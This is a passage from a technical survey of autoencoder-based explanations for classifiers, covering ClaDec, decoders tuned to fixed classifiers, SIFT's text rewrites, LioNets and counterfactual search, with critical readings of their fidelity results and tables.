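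They tried this on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing, using the last convolutional layer of a VGG network (a common design for image classifiers). Raising α from 0 to 0.9 increased the reconstruction error by only 11%, and the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the reconstructions rose from 88.2% to 90.1%. At α = 1, the error was 38 times as large as at α = 0, accuracy rose by just another 0.2 percentage points, and people could no longer recognise the images. At intermediate values, the images were recognisable but more alike. For example, handbag handles varied in shape near α = 0 but became fairly uniform as α increased.

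Schneider and Vlachos describe this as a trade-off between comprehensibility and fidelity, in which a higher α gives more fidelity. The claim about fidelity is doubtful, because the added term rewards any image that the classifier labels correctly, whether or not it does so for the same reasons as for the original. The unrecognisable images at α = 1 are an extreme case.

The term also uses the correct label instead of the classifier's prediction. When the classifier mistakes a sandal for a sneaker, training pushes the decoder towards an image that the classifier would call a sandal, which could hide the mistake that needs explaining. Replacing Y with the classifier's prediction for the original image would avoid this.

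### New classifiers trained on the reconstructions

To measure fidelity, Schneider and Vlachos trained one classifier from scratch on ClaDec's reconstructions and another on the reference's, then compared their accuracy. They reasoned that a faithful explanation of a good classifier should help with the classifier's task. If ClaDec's images are further from the originals but still produce a better classifier, they must have kept the information that matters for the task.

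They used Fashion-MNIST, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs in 100 classes). For each dataset they decoded five layers of a VGG network and five of a ResNet, a design in which shortcuts carry information past some of the layers. These are the ResNet results for the last two layers, averaged over five runs:

| Dataset | Layer | Error, ClaDec | Error, reference | Accuracy, ClaDec | Accuracy, reference |
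|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Last | 0.172 | 0.019 | 0.995 | 0.983 |
| MNIST | One earlier | 0.015 | 0.0004 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Last | 0.144 | 0.029 | 0.916 | 0.922 |
| Fashion-MNIST | One earlier | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.935 | 0.926 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last | 0.185 | 0.071 | 0.389 | 0.508 |
| CIFAR-100 | One earlier | 0.057 | 0.002 | 0.602 | 0.532 |

ClaDec had a higher reconstruction error than the reference autoencoder in 29 of the 30 comparisons across both networks. The exception was an early ResNet layer on CIFAR-100, where ClaDec's error was 0.003 and the reference's was 0.005. The reference encoder could in principle have learned the classifier's own weights, so it should never do worse than ClaDec. Its training must have stopped short of the best solution in this case.

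Accuracy was higher on ClaDec's reconstructions in 23 of the 30 comparisons, but by less than one percentage point in 14 of those. The clearest gains were on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with VGG was five to seven points higher at every layer except the last.

At the last layer, ClaDec did worse on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100, with either network. Its worst result was with ResNet on CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.389 against 0.508. In their earlier paper, which used a smaller VGG network, Schneider and Vlachos found the opposite at the last layer on Fashion-MNIST (0.89 for ClaDec against 0.83), so the result seems to depend on the network and how it was trained.

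They attribute the failure to the last layer having only one number per class, few of them active, and to reconstructions that are blurry or resemble a typical member of the class. But these numbers are the logits, and the predicted label is the class with the largest one, so reading it off gives the classifier's own accuracy, which was above 45% on CIFAR-100 for both networks. A new classifier trained on images decoded from the same logits reached only 38.9% with ResNet and 31% with VGG. This is the one layer where we know exactly what determines the label, and the decoder lost some of that information. Squared pixel error gives no special weight to the details that separate one class from another.

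### Useful for the task or faithful to the classifier?

Even where ClaDec scores higher, accuracy measures only agreement with the correct labels, so a reconstruction that corrects the classifier's mistakes would improve the score while misrepresenting the classifier. The recovered cross-entropy of SAEs has the same problem.

Zhang and colleagues had this problem with their explainers. They trained alternative versions on the correct labels instead of the classifier's activations, and for two of the three networks these versions made fewer errors than the classifier (5.22% against 6.12% in one case). Zhang and colleagues declined to treat the alternative versions' features as explanations, because those features came from the labels and not from the classifier.

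The fidelity of reconstructions, measured by the accuracy of a new classifier trained on them, can be only weakly related to the original classifier's accuracy. Schneider and Vlachos decoded a network with random weights, which labelled 10% of the images correctly, as guessing among ten classes would. A new classifier trained on its reconstructions reached 85%. After the original classifier had trained for 64 passes through the data, its accuracy had risen by about 80 points to 90.4%, while that of a new classifier trained on its reconstructions had risen by less than five points to 89.5%.

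Subtracting the reference's score, as Schneider and Vlachos do, helps somewhat. The difference rose from −3.6 points for the untrained network to +0.6 for the trained one, which is evidence that training makes a layer's contents more useful for the task. Showing which of those contents the classifier uses would take a different test, since two classifiers could be equally accurate while one relied on a shoe's shape and the other on its sole.

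A substitution test on the original classifier would be more direct, provided it included the images the classifier gets wrong. A mismatch in the logits would be evidence against the reconstruction.

### Covering parts of the image

Schneider and Vlachos also compared ClaDec with GradCAM, an attribution method that uses a layer's activations and gradients to highlight regions of an image. They covered one 12-by-12-pixel square of a 32-by-32 image with grey, at 16 possible positions. To score a square O with ClaDec, they measured how much the reconstruction changed within it:

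R(O) = Σ_{i∈O} (X̂ᵢ^covered − X̂ᵢ)²

For GradCAM, they scored each square by adding up the highlighting inside it. They then measured the classifier's accuracy with each image's highest-scoring square covered, and again with its lowest-scoring square covered. If a method correctly identifies the regions the classifier relies on, the gap between the two accuracies should be large.

With VGG, ClaDec produced a larger accuracy gap than GradCAM in eight of nine comparisons. At the last layer on CIFAR-100, for example, accuracy was 27.7% with ClaDec's highest-scoring square covered and 39.9% with its lowest-scoring square covered. GradCAM's gap there was zero because that layer has no spatial layout, so every pixel gets the same score. With ResNet, whose layers keep more of the layout, ClaDec's gap was larger in only four of nine comparisons, and it was smaller in all three on CIFAR-100. At the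 third-last layer, ClaDec's gap was 0.4 points and GradCAM's was 10.5.

This is better evidence about faithfulness than the new classifiers provide, because it measures how the original classifier responds to changes in the input. But it is evidence only about locations, and Schneider and Vlachos point out a flaw in ClaDec's score. Early layers preserve almost everything, so a grey square is reconstructed as a grey square wherever it is placed. The score then depends on how much the covered area differed from grey. In pictures of a mouse and a woman, it ranked a piece of white background as most relevant and part of the subject as least relevant.

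### What people saw in the reconstructions

For a user study, Schneider and Vlachos recruited 59 people, most of whom did not know what deep learning is. Each compared five Fashion-MNIST images with ClaDec's reconstructions from the second-to-last layer of a VGG network and described what the AI had kept or changed. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, 40% a particular feature, 29% colour or grey tone and 24% pattern or texture. The researchers judged 98% of the answers valid. One participant wrote that the AI "preserves the shape, but erases the patterns and also the zipper".

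The instructions had mentioned shape, texture and grey tone, which may have prompted some of these answers. Schneider and Vlachos also left out the reference reconstructions to keep the task simple, and chose a setting where the decoder's own distortions were small. The study shows that people without training can describe the differences between two pictures. The participants could not know whether the classifier had used the zipper, and nobody tested this by removing zippers from the originals. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the study provides evidence about plausibility.

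### Information present and information used

Suppose a decoder rebuilds a detail well. The classifier may still not use it. Dosovitskiy and Brox changed the hue of a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions, and decoded each one from AlexNet's 1,000 logits. The colours came back accurately. They then decoded the logits with the five largest set to zero, and again with all except the five largest set to zero. The quality of the image depended mostly on the small logits, but the label depends only on the largest one. Most of the information that made the apple recognisable was therefore present in the output and irrelevant to the label. (Colour did matter for some classifications, as they note, but they learned that from changing the colour and looking at the predictions.)

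The untrained network's labels were no better than guesses, but its layers allowed a better reconstruction than the trained classifier's, with an error of 5.4 against 6.1. Schneider and Vlachos explain that random projections preserve the distances between images fairly well, and that training for classification partly destroys this property.

A decoder can reconstruct a detail accurately even if the layer has not kept it, because decoders learn which properties usually occur together and fill in the missing ones. Dosovitskiy and Brox decoded three older kinds of image features, all computed from greyscale pictures, and their decoder still coloured sky, sea, grass and trees, quite often correctly. If a layer keeps only one property of the input, and a second property has a correlation of ρ with it, the best linear decoder recovers a share ρ² of the second property's variance, or 81% when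 the correlation is 0.9. Comparison with a reference autoencoder would not reveal that the colour was filled in, because the autoencoder would show green grass as well. Unusual inputs are a better check, since a decoder that fills in the typical colour will turn a blue apple red.

ClaDec's explanations rely mainly on the opposite inference, that a poorly rebuilt detail was not used. Schneider and Vlachos write that concepts missing from the reconstruction are not relevant. They motivate this with a linear model much like the classifier of length and hostility, in which the decoder rebuilds the number that the model uses and loses the other. In that model the layer and the decision are the same, but a deep classifier can use a detail early on and keep only the result, so a detail that is poorly rebuilt may still have been used.

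A toxicity classifier might check a comment against 200 slurs and store only a single number, set to 1 if it finds any of them. A decoder attached to that layer cannot recover which slur the comment contained, so it would output some average of the possibilities. The slur would be missing from the reconstruction, but a reference autoencoder with a larger code could well preserve it. An auditor following ClaDec's rule would then attribute the loss to the classifier and conclude that the slur did not matter, even though it was the only reason for the label.

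Decoding several layers gives more evidence about whether the classifier used a detail, but does not settle the question. If the slur is recoverable from layer 3 but not from layer 4, the classifier may have used it in between or dropped it. If a detail is absent from a layer, it can affect later layers only through what earlier layers have already computed from it. Absence is also hard to establish with one decoder, as the logits on CIFAR-100 showed.

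The ResNet mislabelled a CIFAR-100 photograph of a black girl with fluffy hair, and the reconstruction from its last layer showed a white woman. Schneider and Vlachos interpret this as the classifier failing to pick up less common looks. The reconstruction suggests that the final activation was close to those of more common training images, but it cannot show whether her hair or skin colour caused the wrong label. Testing that would require changing the hair or skin colour in the photograph, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the logits change.

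The same test is easy to run on a comment, where an auditor can delete or replace a word, but decoding a comment is harder. When several photographs are plausible, a decoder can output their average, and the blur shows the uncertainty. Comments can't be averaged into a readable comment, and a decoder that picks one fluent sentence instead would hide the uncertainty. LioNets also decodes a classifier's layer and has a version for text, but it uses the decoder to generate altered inputs around a single decision rather than to show what the layer has kept.

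## Training an autoencoder to suit a fixed classifier

ClaDec uses the classifier itself as the encoder. Palacio and colleagues instead put a complete autoencoder in front of the classifier, hoping that the autoencoder's changes to a photograph will show what the classifier uses. Other researchers have adapted the method to text and sound.

### Two rounds of training

Palacio and colleagues started with SegNet, an autoencoder made of two VGG-16 networks, the second with its layers in reverse order. As the encoder shrinks an image, it records the position of each value it keeps, and the decoder uses these positions to put details back in place.

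They first trained SegNet on about 92 million Flickr photographs to minimise the squared pixel error. Then they placed it in front of a classifier C that was already trained on ImageNet, and minimised

Loss(C(D(E(x))), y)

where E is the encoder, D the decoder and y the correct label. Only the decoder's weights changed in this second round, which gave better results than updating the encoder too. They did this separately for five classifiers, so each one got its own tuned autoencoder.

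The second round leaves out the pixel error, which is equivalent to setting α = 1 in ClaDec. Schneider and Vlachos's images became unrecognisable at that setting, but the photographs here stayed recognisable, probably because the decoder started from a good solution and the recorded positions carry much of the layout past the bottleneck.

The loss does little to make the tuned decoder disregard whatever does not help the classifier, although Palacio and colleagues expect it to. If the classifier ignores a detail completely, changing that detail doesn't change the loss, so the decoder can go on reproducing it. The detail disappears only as a side effect of other changes to the decoder's weights. A new tint in every reconstruction, however, may be there because the classifier responds to it. So an unchanged detail is not evidence that the classifier uses it, and a lost detail is only weak evidence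 that the classifier ignores it.

### When the reconstruction beats the original

These are the percentages of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs that each classifier labelled correctly:

| Classifier | Original | Plain autoencoder | Tuned autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 32.30 | 31.08 | 34.85 |
| AlexNet | 54.96 | 51.89 | 56.13 |
| VGG-16 | 71.35 | 67.59 | 71.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 74.02 | 71.19 | 74.94 |
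| Inception v3 | 77.12 | 74.42 | 76.71 |

The autoencoder trained only to reconstruct lowered each classifier's score by one to four points. Tuning the autoencoder raised every classifier's score above its original level, except Inception's.

A reconstruction cannot contain more information about the label than the photograph does, but it can present that information in a form the classifier handles better. The decoder learned to do this from the correct labels, so it does part of the classifying. LeNet-5, by far the weakest of the five classifiers, improved the most.

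ResNet's gain of 0.92 points amounts to 460 photographs. ResNet therefore labelled at least 460 photographs wrongly from the original and correctly from the reconstruction, and possibly many more, because the gain is a net figure. For these photographs, the reconstruction cannot explain the original decision because it led to a different one.

Palacio and colleagues also added random noise to the photographs. At every noise level, the classifiers did better on tuned reconstructions of the noisy images than on the noisy images, while plain reconstructions made them do worse. The researchers take this as evidence that the decoder has learned which information its classifier needs. It is also evidence that the decoder helps the classifier by removing noise the classifier could not handle alone.

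Such help can be extreme when researchers train an explainer and a classifier together. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that the explainer can then encode the prediction in the explanation. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) gives the simple example of an explainer that outputs a full stop for every positive text and a comma for every negative one. The classifier can then recover the label perfectly from punctuation that explains nothing. Palacio and colleagues' method is safer because a frozen classifier cannot learn an arbitrary code like this. But the decoder can still exploit any pattern that the classifier already associates with a label.

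### One classifier, another's reconstructions

To compare what the classifiers use, Palacio and colleagues gave each one the reconstructions made for the others. The columns show the accuracy of the classifier that received the images, in per cent:

| Autoencoder tuned for | LeNet-5 | AlexNet | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 34.8 | 30.8 | 4.2 | 47.3 | 43.5 |
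| AlexNet | 2.1 | 56.1 | 1.0 | 9.3 | 53.8 |
| VGG-16 | 29.3 | 53.6 | 71.6 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.6 | 49.7 | 7.1 | 74.9 | 72.5 |
| Inception v3 | 18.3 | 30.2 | 45.6 | 45.4 | 76.7 |

ResNet scored 73.0% on the images made for VGG, only a point below its score on the originals, but VGG scored 7.1% on the images made for ResNet. Palacio and colleagues infer that VGG uses the input most fully and that ResNet needs much less of it.

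They put a number on this by dividing the accuracy of classifier j on classifier i's images by the lower of the two classifiers' own accuracies:

ratio = acc(j on i's images) / min(acc(i), acc(j))

For VGG on ResNet's images, the ratio is 7.1 / 71.6, or about 0.10. The paper concludes that classifiers like ResNet can use 10% or less of the original input.

This conclusion does not follow, because the ratio measures how badly VGG does on ResNet's images, not a share of their pixels or information. If those images had lost 90% of what identifies an object, the other classifiers should have failed too, but Inception scored 72.5% on them and AlexNet 49.7%. The images still contained most of the information about the label, but in a form that VGG could not use.

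VGG may rank first for a simpler reason. Its reconstructions differ least from the originals, so any classifier trained on ordinary photographs should handle them well.

A second measurement, normalised mutual information, estimates how much information a reconstruction retains about the original pixels. VGG's autoencoder preserved the most, followed by those for Inception, LeNet-5, ResNet and AlexNet. Palacio and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the measure counts everything in the image that survived tuning, whether or not the classifier uses it. The ranking also fits the cross-test imperfectly, since ResNet scored only 45.4% on Inception's images, which ranked second.

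### Tints and checkerboards

The images tuned for AlexNet have a pink hue, and those tuned for Inception lack blue and have a yellow-brown tint. The images for ResNet and Inception have lighter shadows and darker highlights than the originals. A regular checkerboard pattern covers the images for AlexNet and ResNet. VGG was not trained on images with these distortions, so its 7.1% may reflect the distortions as well as any missing information.

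The checkerboards may come from the way the gradients are computed. A convolutional layer moves a small window across the image. In AlexNet's first layer, this window is 11 pixels wide and moves four pixels at a time, so a pixel falls into two or three windows along each axis, and four to nine overall. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that this uneven overlap can give some pixels much larger gradients than their neighbours, more or less arbitrarily.

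In *Could Deconv-Checkerboard-Artefacts explain this?*, an online forum thread, a reader suggested that Palacio and colleagues' decoders had picked up this pattern. VGG's windows move one pixel at a time and its images show much less of a pattern, which supports the idea. Palacio granted that backpropagation through the classifier could cause the checkerboards, but pointed out that Inception has a window three pixels wide that moves two at a time, and its images show no visible checkerboard. By the same arithmetic, Inception's pixels fall into between one and four windows, which is even more uneven than in AlexNet, so uneven overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

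Palacio also argued that the cause hardly matters, because a pixel with the same value in every reconstruction carries no information about the photograph, and ResNet does well without it. This is true of the reconstructions, but neighbouring pixels in the original photograph are nearly alike, so ResNet may well use a pixel there even if the surrounding pixels can make up for its loss.

Retraining offers a way to separate unfamiliarity from missing information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes removing part of the input from all the images and training a new model on what is left, because without retraining it is unclear which of the two caused a drop in accuracy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still counts this among the more defensible tests of faithfulness, though an expensive one. Here it would mean training a new VGG on ResNet's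 reconstructions. If the new VGG scored about 70%, the information must have been there all along. (It would not show that ResNet used the same information, since the new VGG could have found something that ResNet ignores.)

An experiment by Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, suggests what might happen. They looked for a small set of pixels S that is enough for a classifier to stay confident in its label c when all the other pixels take the average value:

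f_c(x_S) ≥ τ

Here f_c is the probability of label c, x_S is the image with only the pixels in S kept, and τ is a threshold such as 0.9. In images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they kept only the 5% of pixels that mattered most to one ResNet-18. That network labelled 94.8% of the reduced images correctly, but a second ResNet-18 trained on the same data was correct on only 25.8% of them. Networks trained from scratch on such reduced images reached about 95% accuracy. So even a near-identical classifier can fail on images that contain enough information to identify the object.

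Carter and colleagues chose the pixels using the first network's prediction, so the pixels' arrangement may signal the label, much as the full stop and comma do. Either way, the reduced images predicted the label, and the second ResNet-18 could not use them without training.

Carter and colleagues also measured an actual share of the input, which Palacio and colleagues' ratio does not. Inception v3 needed on average about 9% of an ImageNet photograph's pixels to reach 90% confidence. The similarity to Palacio and colleagues' figure is a coincidence. For a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient pixels were mostly the edge of the plate and the table. The search does not show whether Inception also used the pizza when it was visible. On the CIFAR-10 networks, a different search found different sets of pixels that were also sufficient.

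### The text version

Words, unlike the pixel values in an image, can't change gradually. A text decoder computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and outputs one word. A small change to the decoder's weights shifts the probabilities but usually leaves the chosen word the same, so the classifier's loss doesn't change. The gradient of that loss with respect to the decoder's weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't use it to improve the decoder.

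Pfeiffer, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *What do Deep Networks Like to Read?*, got round this with the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax estimator. They call the whole method SIFT, for Susceptibility Identification through Fine-Tuning. If π_j is the probability the decoder gives to word j, the estimator computes

ỹ_j = exp((log π_j + g_j)/τ) / Σ_v exp((log π_v + g_v)/τ)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The g's are random numbers that make the choice of word a random draw in accordance with the probabilities, and τ, called the temperature, controls how strongly the weights concentrate on the top word. On the way forward, the classifier receives only the word with the largest ỹ. On the way back, training uses the gradient of the smooth weights ỹ, as if the classifier had received a mixture of words.

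Suppose the decoder gives "dull" a probability of 0.5, "slow" 0.3 and "fun" 0.2. With τ = 0.9 and the random numbers set to zero, the weights are about 0.52, 0.29 and 0.19. The classifier receives only "dull", but the gradient shows whether more weight on "fun" would lower the loss. This is an approximation, because the gradient is for a mixture that the classifier never received.

The autoencoder was a recurrent network that could reproduce 99% of the tokens in the test datasets before tuning. Pfeiffer and colleagues tuned copies of its decoder for three classifiers of film reviews, and compared the tuned texts with the originals. One review described a screenplay as "so clever you want to hate it":

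- The Deep Averaging Network (DAN) averages the vectors of all the words. Its tuned text repeated "screenplay" and ended in a long run of "hate". Across the dataset, nouns rose by 93% and adjectives by 66%, while prepositions fell by 62%.
- The convolutional network (CNN) responds to short phrases and keeps only the strongest response of each kind. Its tuned text filled the gaps with brackets and words like "on" and "in", and the numbers of nouns and adjectives hardly changed.
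- The tuned text for the recurrent network (RNN) repeated some words and replaced others with the marker for an unknown word, which became 82% more common.

Pfeiffer and colleagues attribute these differences to the architectures. Repetition suits a classifier that averages, because a word that occurs five times in a ten-word text makes up half the average. A second "hate" adds nothing for the CNN once the first has produced the strongest response. The RNN may have learned to skip unknown words.

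This is plausible, but the patterns also depend on the data. The DAN's texts had 93% more nouns on the reviews but 9% fewer on sentences from medical abstracts, while punctuation in the CNN's texts fell by 14% on the reviews and rose by 78% on the abstracts. The repeated "hate" is also strange, since the review is positive and the decoder was supposed to help the classifier classify it as positive.

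Tuning also exaggerates the sentiment of texts, which makes the classifier's task easier, as it did with the photographs. Pfeiffer and colleagues used a sentiment dictionary to score adjectives and found that they became more positive in positive reviews and more negative in negative ones, for all three classifiers. A decoder tuned for a toxicity classifier might turn a mildly rude comment into a string of insults, which would do little to help a moderator understand why the classifier had flagged the original.

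### Flipping the labels

In their second experiment, Pfeiffer and colleagues used the same setup to change the RNN's decisions. They tuned the decoder on wrong labels, so that it learned to rewrite negative reviews so the classifier classified them as positive, and vice versa. An added penalty kept the average word vector of the new text close to that of the original.

The classifier gave the rewritten reviews the wrong label 98% of the time in both directions, and did the same for two classes of medical sentences 98% and 99% of the time. Often the decoder had changed the meaning. For example, "Now it's a bad, embarrassing movie" became "good, unexpected", and a classifier should change its label in response to that.

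Natural language inference is the more revealing case. Here a classifier predicts whether a first sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The decoder rewrote only the first sentence, without access to the second. Its rewrites changed the classifier's output from "implies" to "contradicts" in 70% of cases, but from "contradicts" to "neither" in only 30%. In one example, the first sentence described adults and their children riding on a small red train, and the second said that there were people on the train. The rewritten first sentence was a jumble that still mentioned people and a train but added the word "sleeping", and the classifier labelled the pair a contradiction.

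Earlier research had found that "sleeping" and "cat" are artifacts in this dataset, words that correlate with the label "contradicts" because of how people wrote the examples. Counting words in the dataset can reveal such artifacts, but not whether a classifier has learned them. The rewritten sentences are moderate evidence that this classifier had learned them. The ranking of SIFT's words had a correlation of 0.37 with the ranking from word counts, and the two lists' top five words did not overlap. The decoder also changed several words at once, so a researcher would still need to insert "sleeping" on its own and see whether the label changes.

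Researchers could use the same experiment on a toxicity classifier to look for words, such as the names of groups, that make it label harmless comments as toxic. Unlike the swapping test by Wang and colleagues, this would not require a list of suspect words in advance.

Pfeiffer and colleagues found that tuning was extremely sensitive to its settings. A learning rate of 0.00005 and a temperature of 0.9 worked for most tasks, and randomly dropping words from the decoder's output made training much more stable. They report one figure per classifier, without the spread over repeated runs, so part of the difference between the RNN and the CNN could come from the tuning.

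The audio version passes raw sound waves through an autoencoder to classifiers of environmental sounds, using five-second recordings in 50 classes. Of three classifiers, a MobileNet with added attention layers had the most distinctive reconstructions. Low frequencies also seemed to hold most of the information for this task. Further experiments varied the MobileNet's design to find out which parts made its reconstructions distinctive. Pfeiffer and colleagues' comparison of architectures did not include this step.

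### Enough to decide

If a classifier gives a tuned reconstruction the same label as the original input, the reconstruction contains enough information for that label. For example, if a toxicity classifier still flags a comment after the decoder has reduced it to one repeated word, the classifier does not need grammar to flag it.

The content that decides the label of a reconstruction may differ from the content that decided the label of the original. Suppose a comment contains a veiled threat and no insults, and the classifier correctly calls it toxic. A decoder tuned on correct labels might replace the threat with an insult, because insults raise the toxic logit more reliably. The classifier would still call the reconstruction toxic, but the explanation would be based on an insult that was never in the comment.

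Finding the reason for a classifier's decision on the original input requires changing that input. For example, photographs reconstructed by the autoencoder tuned to Inception lack blue, so a researcher could remove the blue from ordinary photographs and measure how much Inception's logits change. Little change would be direct evidence that Inception makes little use of blue. Methods that alter the latent code test individual decisions in a similar way.

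In a more recent design, the autoencoder cannot add anything to the image. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation*, train it to output only a mask m of zeros and ones, so the explanation e = m ⊙ x is the original image with some pixels blacked out. The loss favors small masks and uses the classifier's own prediction instead of the correct label, so the method can also explain mistakes. When a ResNet-18 misclassified a wooden toilet seat as a paintbrush, the mask kept little except the decorative print on the seat.

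The loss also asks the masked image to produce activations like the original's at five layers:

L_act = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e))

Here φ_ℓ is the activation at layer ℓ, d is a distance and α_ℓ is a weight. Matching activations comes closer to the original decision than matching the label alone, because a reconstruction that produces the same label through a different computation should have different activations. *EXP-CAM* (2025), which develops the method further, overstates this by claiming that such terms ensure the same internal computation. The loss only encourages similar activations, and it balances that aim against making the mask smaller. For one photograph of a dog, the mask kept about 5% of the pixels and the classifier was more confident than on the full photograph, which means that some of the hidden pixels had lowered its original confidence in the label.

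## Explaining one decision by changing the latent code

A photograph with 95% of its pixels blacked out looks like nothing in a classifier's training data, and neither does a comment with half its words missing. LIME, the method that Mathew and colleagues compared with attention, depends on such comments. To explain one decision, it makes many copies of the comment, deletes randomly chosen words from each, and records the classifier's output. It then fits a linear model by minimising

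Σᵢ π(xᵢ) · (f(xᵢ) − w · mᵢ)²

Here f(xᵢ) is the classifier's probability for the copy xᵢ, mᵢ is a list of ones and zeros marking which words the copy keeps, and π(xᵢ) is larger for copies closer to the original. The fitted weights w are the words' scores.

Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". The classifier learned from ordinary sentences, so its output on such fragments may be a poor guide to how it treats full ones. LIME's scores can also look odd. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), LIME gave a high score to "is" as evidence for counter speech (replies that oppose hate) and to "you" as evidence for neutral speech.

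A word's odd score is not necessarily wrong, because the classifier may rely on that word. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) masks words in a prompt and counts how often a language model's continuation is toxic. For one prompt about Hillary, masking either "that" or "Hillary" lowered the count from 19 in 100 to zero. Masking alone cannot show whether "that" matters to the model or whether the broken sentence led it to write about something else.

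Researchers can also produce variants with an autoencoder by encoding the comment, changing the code slightly and decoding the result. If the decoder has learned what comments look like, the variant should read like a real comment. For example, "sick joke" should become "stupid joke" rather than "joke".

### How LioNets works

Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas (2019), in *LioNets*, applied this idea to the classifier's own activations:

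1. They remove the last layer of a trained classifier and freeze the rest, which becomes the encoder. The code h is the activation of the penultimate layer.
2. They train a decoder to rebuild the comment from h.
3. They make variants of h by changing one unit at a time, multiplying its value by 0, ¼, ½, 2 or 4.
4. They decode each variant into words and run the whole classifier on the result.
5. They fit a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, that predicts the classifier's probability from the words. A word's score is its weight times its value in the original comment.

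The first two steps match ClaDec, which appeared a year later. The last three replace LIME's deletions.

Mollas and colleagues argue that a small change to the input can cause a large change in the penultimate layer, so LIME's variants may be close to the original in wording but far from it in the activations that determine the label. LIME also repeats many variants when the text is short. Keeping or dropping each word of a six-word comment gives only 2⁶ = 64 versions, yet LIME draws 5,000 samples from them.

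Changing unit j in the penultimate layer by d changes the logit by exactly w_j · d, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate the effect. The units have no names, so steps 4 and 5 translate them into words. But in step 4 the classifier receives the decoded words instead of the altered code. If the decoder is inaccurate, those words will produce a different code from the one the researcher meant to test.

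The variants are not natural text either. This version represents a comment as a list of word frequencies and ignores word order. Mollas and colleagues expect most decoded variants to mean nothing to a person, but they claim that the variants are close to the original in the classifier's activations.

### The disagreement over "are"

Mollas and colleagues trained a hate-speech classifier on 120 hateful and 334 other YouTube comments. It gave "aliens really, Mexicans are people too" a 0.00208 probability of being hateful. LioNets and LIME produced similar explanations, except that LioNets scored "are" as evidence for hate and LIME scored it as evidence against. When the researchers deleted the word, the probability fell to 0.00197, which agrees with LioNets.

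This is very weak evidence. The probability changed by about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the logit by 0.05, from −6.17 to −6.23. A random guess at the direction would be right half the time, and the paper has only one other such case, about the word "wife" in a text message. The test also deletes a word, which is how LIME makes its variants, so it cannot show that deletion is a bad way to probe a classifier.

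They also measured how far the variants of this comment were from the original:

| Method | Distance between word lists | Distance between codes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.396 | 0.944 |
| LioNets | 0.764 | 0.216 |

LioNets' variants are closer than LIME's to the original comment in latent code but further from it in wording, as Mollas and colleagues predicted. However, LioNets' distance of 0.216 was measured before decoding, while LIME's 0.944 was measured by running its altered comments through the encoder. A fair comparison would also encode LioNets' decoded comments, because those are the ones the classifier labelled. Their distance might be much greater than 0.216.

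### A larger test on ETHOS

The extended version, *LIONETS* (Mollas, Bassiliades and Tsoumakas, 2021), adds random noise to the units at three strengths and keeps each value within the range seen in training. It then changes several units at once until there are enough variants, preferably 2,000 or more. The regression gives more weight to variants whose codes are closer to the original's.

They tested it on ETHOS, a dataset of 998 social media comments labelled for hate speech. The classifier was a recurrent network that replaced any word outside its 500-word vocabulary with a marker for "unknown". Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.71 on the test comments.

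Mollas and colleagues trained the decoder on the training and test comments together because the dataset was so small. Its accurate reconstructions of test comments are therefore no evidence that it could reconstruct new ones. A moderator would need explanations for new comments, and the experiment does not show how good those would be.

On the test comments, LioNets' linear model matched the classifier's probabilities much better than LIME's, with an average gap of 0.002 against 0.026. But if all the variants of a comment get almost the same probability, a linear model can match it closely with almost any word scores. A more relevant test is whether changing a word moves the probability as its score predicts. LioNets' scores failed this test 48.5% of the time and LIME's 46.3%, close to the failure rate from guessing the direction. LioNets' explanations also changed about twice as much as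 LIME's when the researchers removed the least important word.

An advantage of LioNets is that its variants contain words the original comment lacks, so it can suggest words to add. One comment told people not to follow certain religions, but the word before "religions" was outside the vocabulary. The classifier gave the comment a 46% probability of hate. Removing "religions" lowered this to 15%, and replacing the first unknown word with "muslims" raised it to 62%. LioNets only proposed the words, and the evidence comes from running the classifier on the edited comments. These large effects suggest that the classifier treats the name of a religious group as evidence of hate, which would be worth testing on harmless comments.

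### The smallest change that alters the label

Adding "muslims" changed the label at a threshold of 0.5, so the altered comment is a counterfactual. *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders* (2025) defines a counterfactual explanation of an input x as a nearby input x′ to which the classifier assigns a different, chosen label.

One way to find a counterfactual is to search the latent space of a trained autoencoder. As *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) describes it, the search uses the classifier's gradients to adjust the code until the decoded input has the desired label, while a penalty keeps the decoded input close to the original. With decoder D and classifier C, one can write this as minimising over z

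Loss(C(D(z)), y′) + λ · distance(D(z), x)

where y′ is the desired label. This adjusts a single code for a single input, whereas Pfeiffer and colleagues' label flipping retrained the decoder for a whole dataset.

The alternative is to change the input directly and use an autoencoder only to judge the result. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, look for a small addition δ to an input x₀ that changes its label t₀. They minimise

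c · f(x₀, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x₀ + δ − AE(x₀ + δ)‖₂²

f(x₀, δ) = max{ Pred(x₀ + δ)_t₀ − max_{i≠t₀} Pred(x₀ + δ)_i , −κ }

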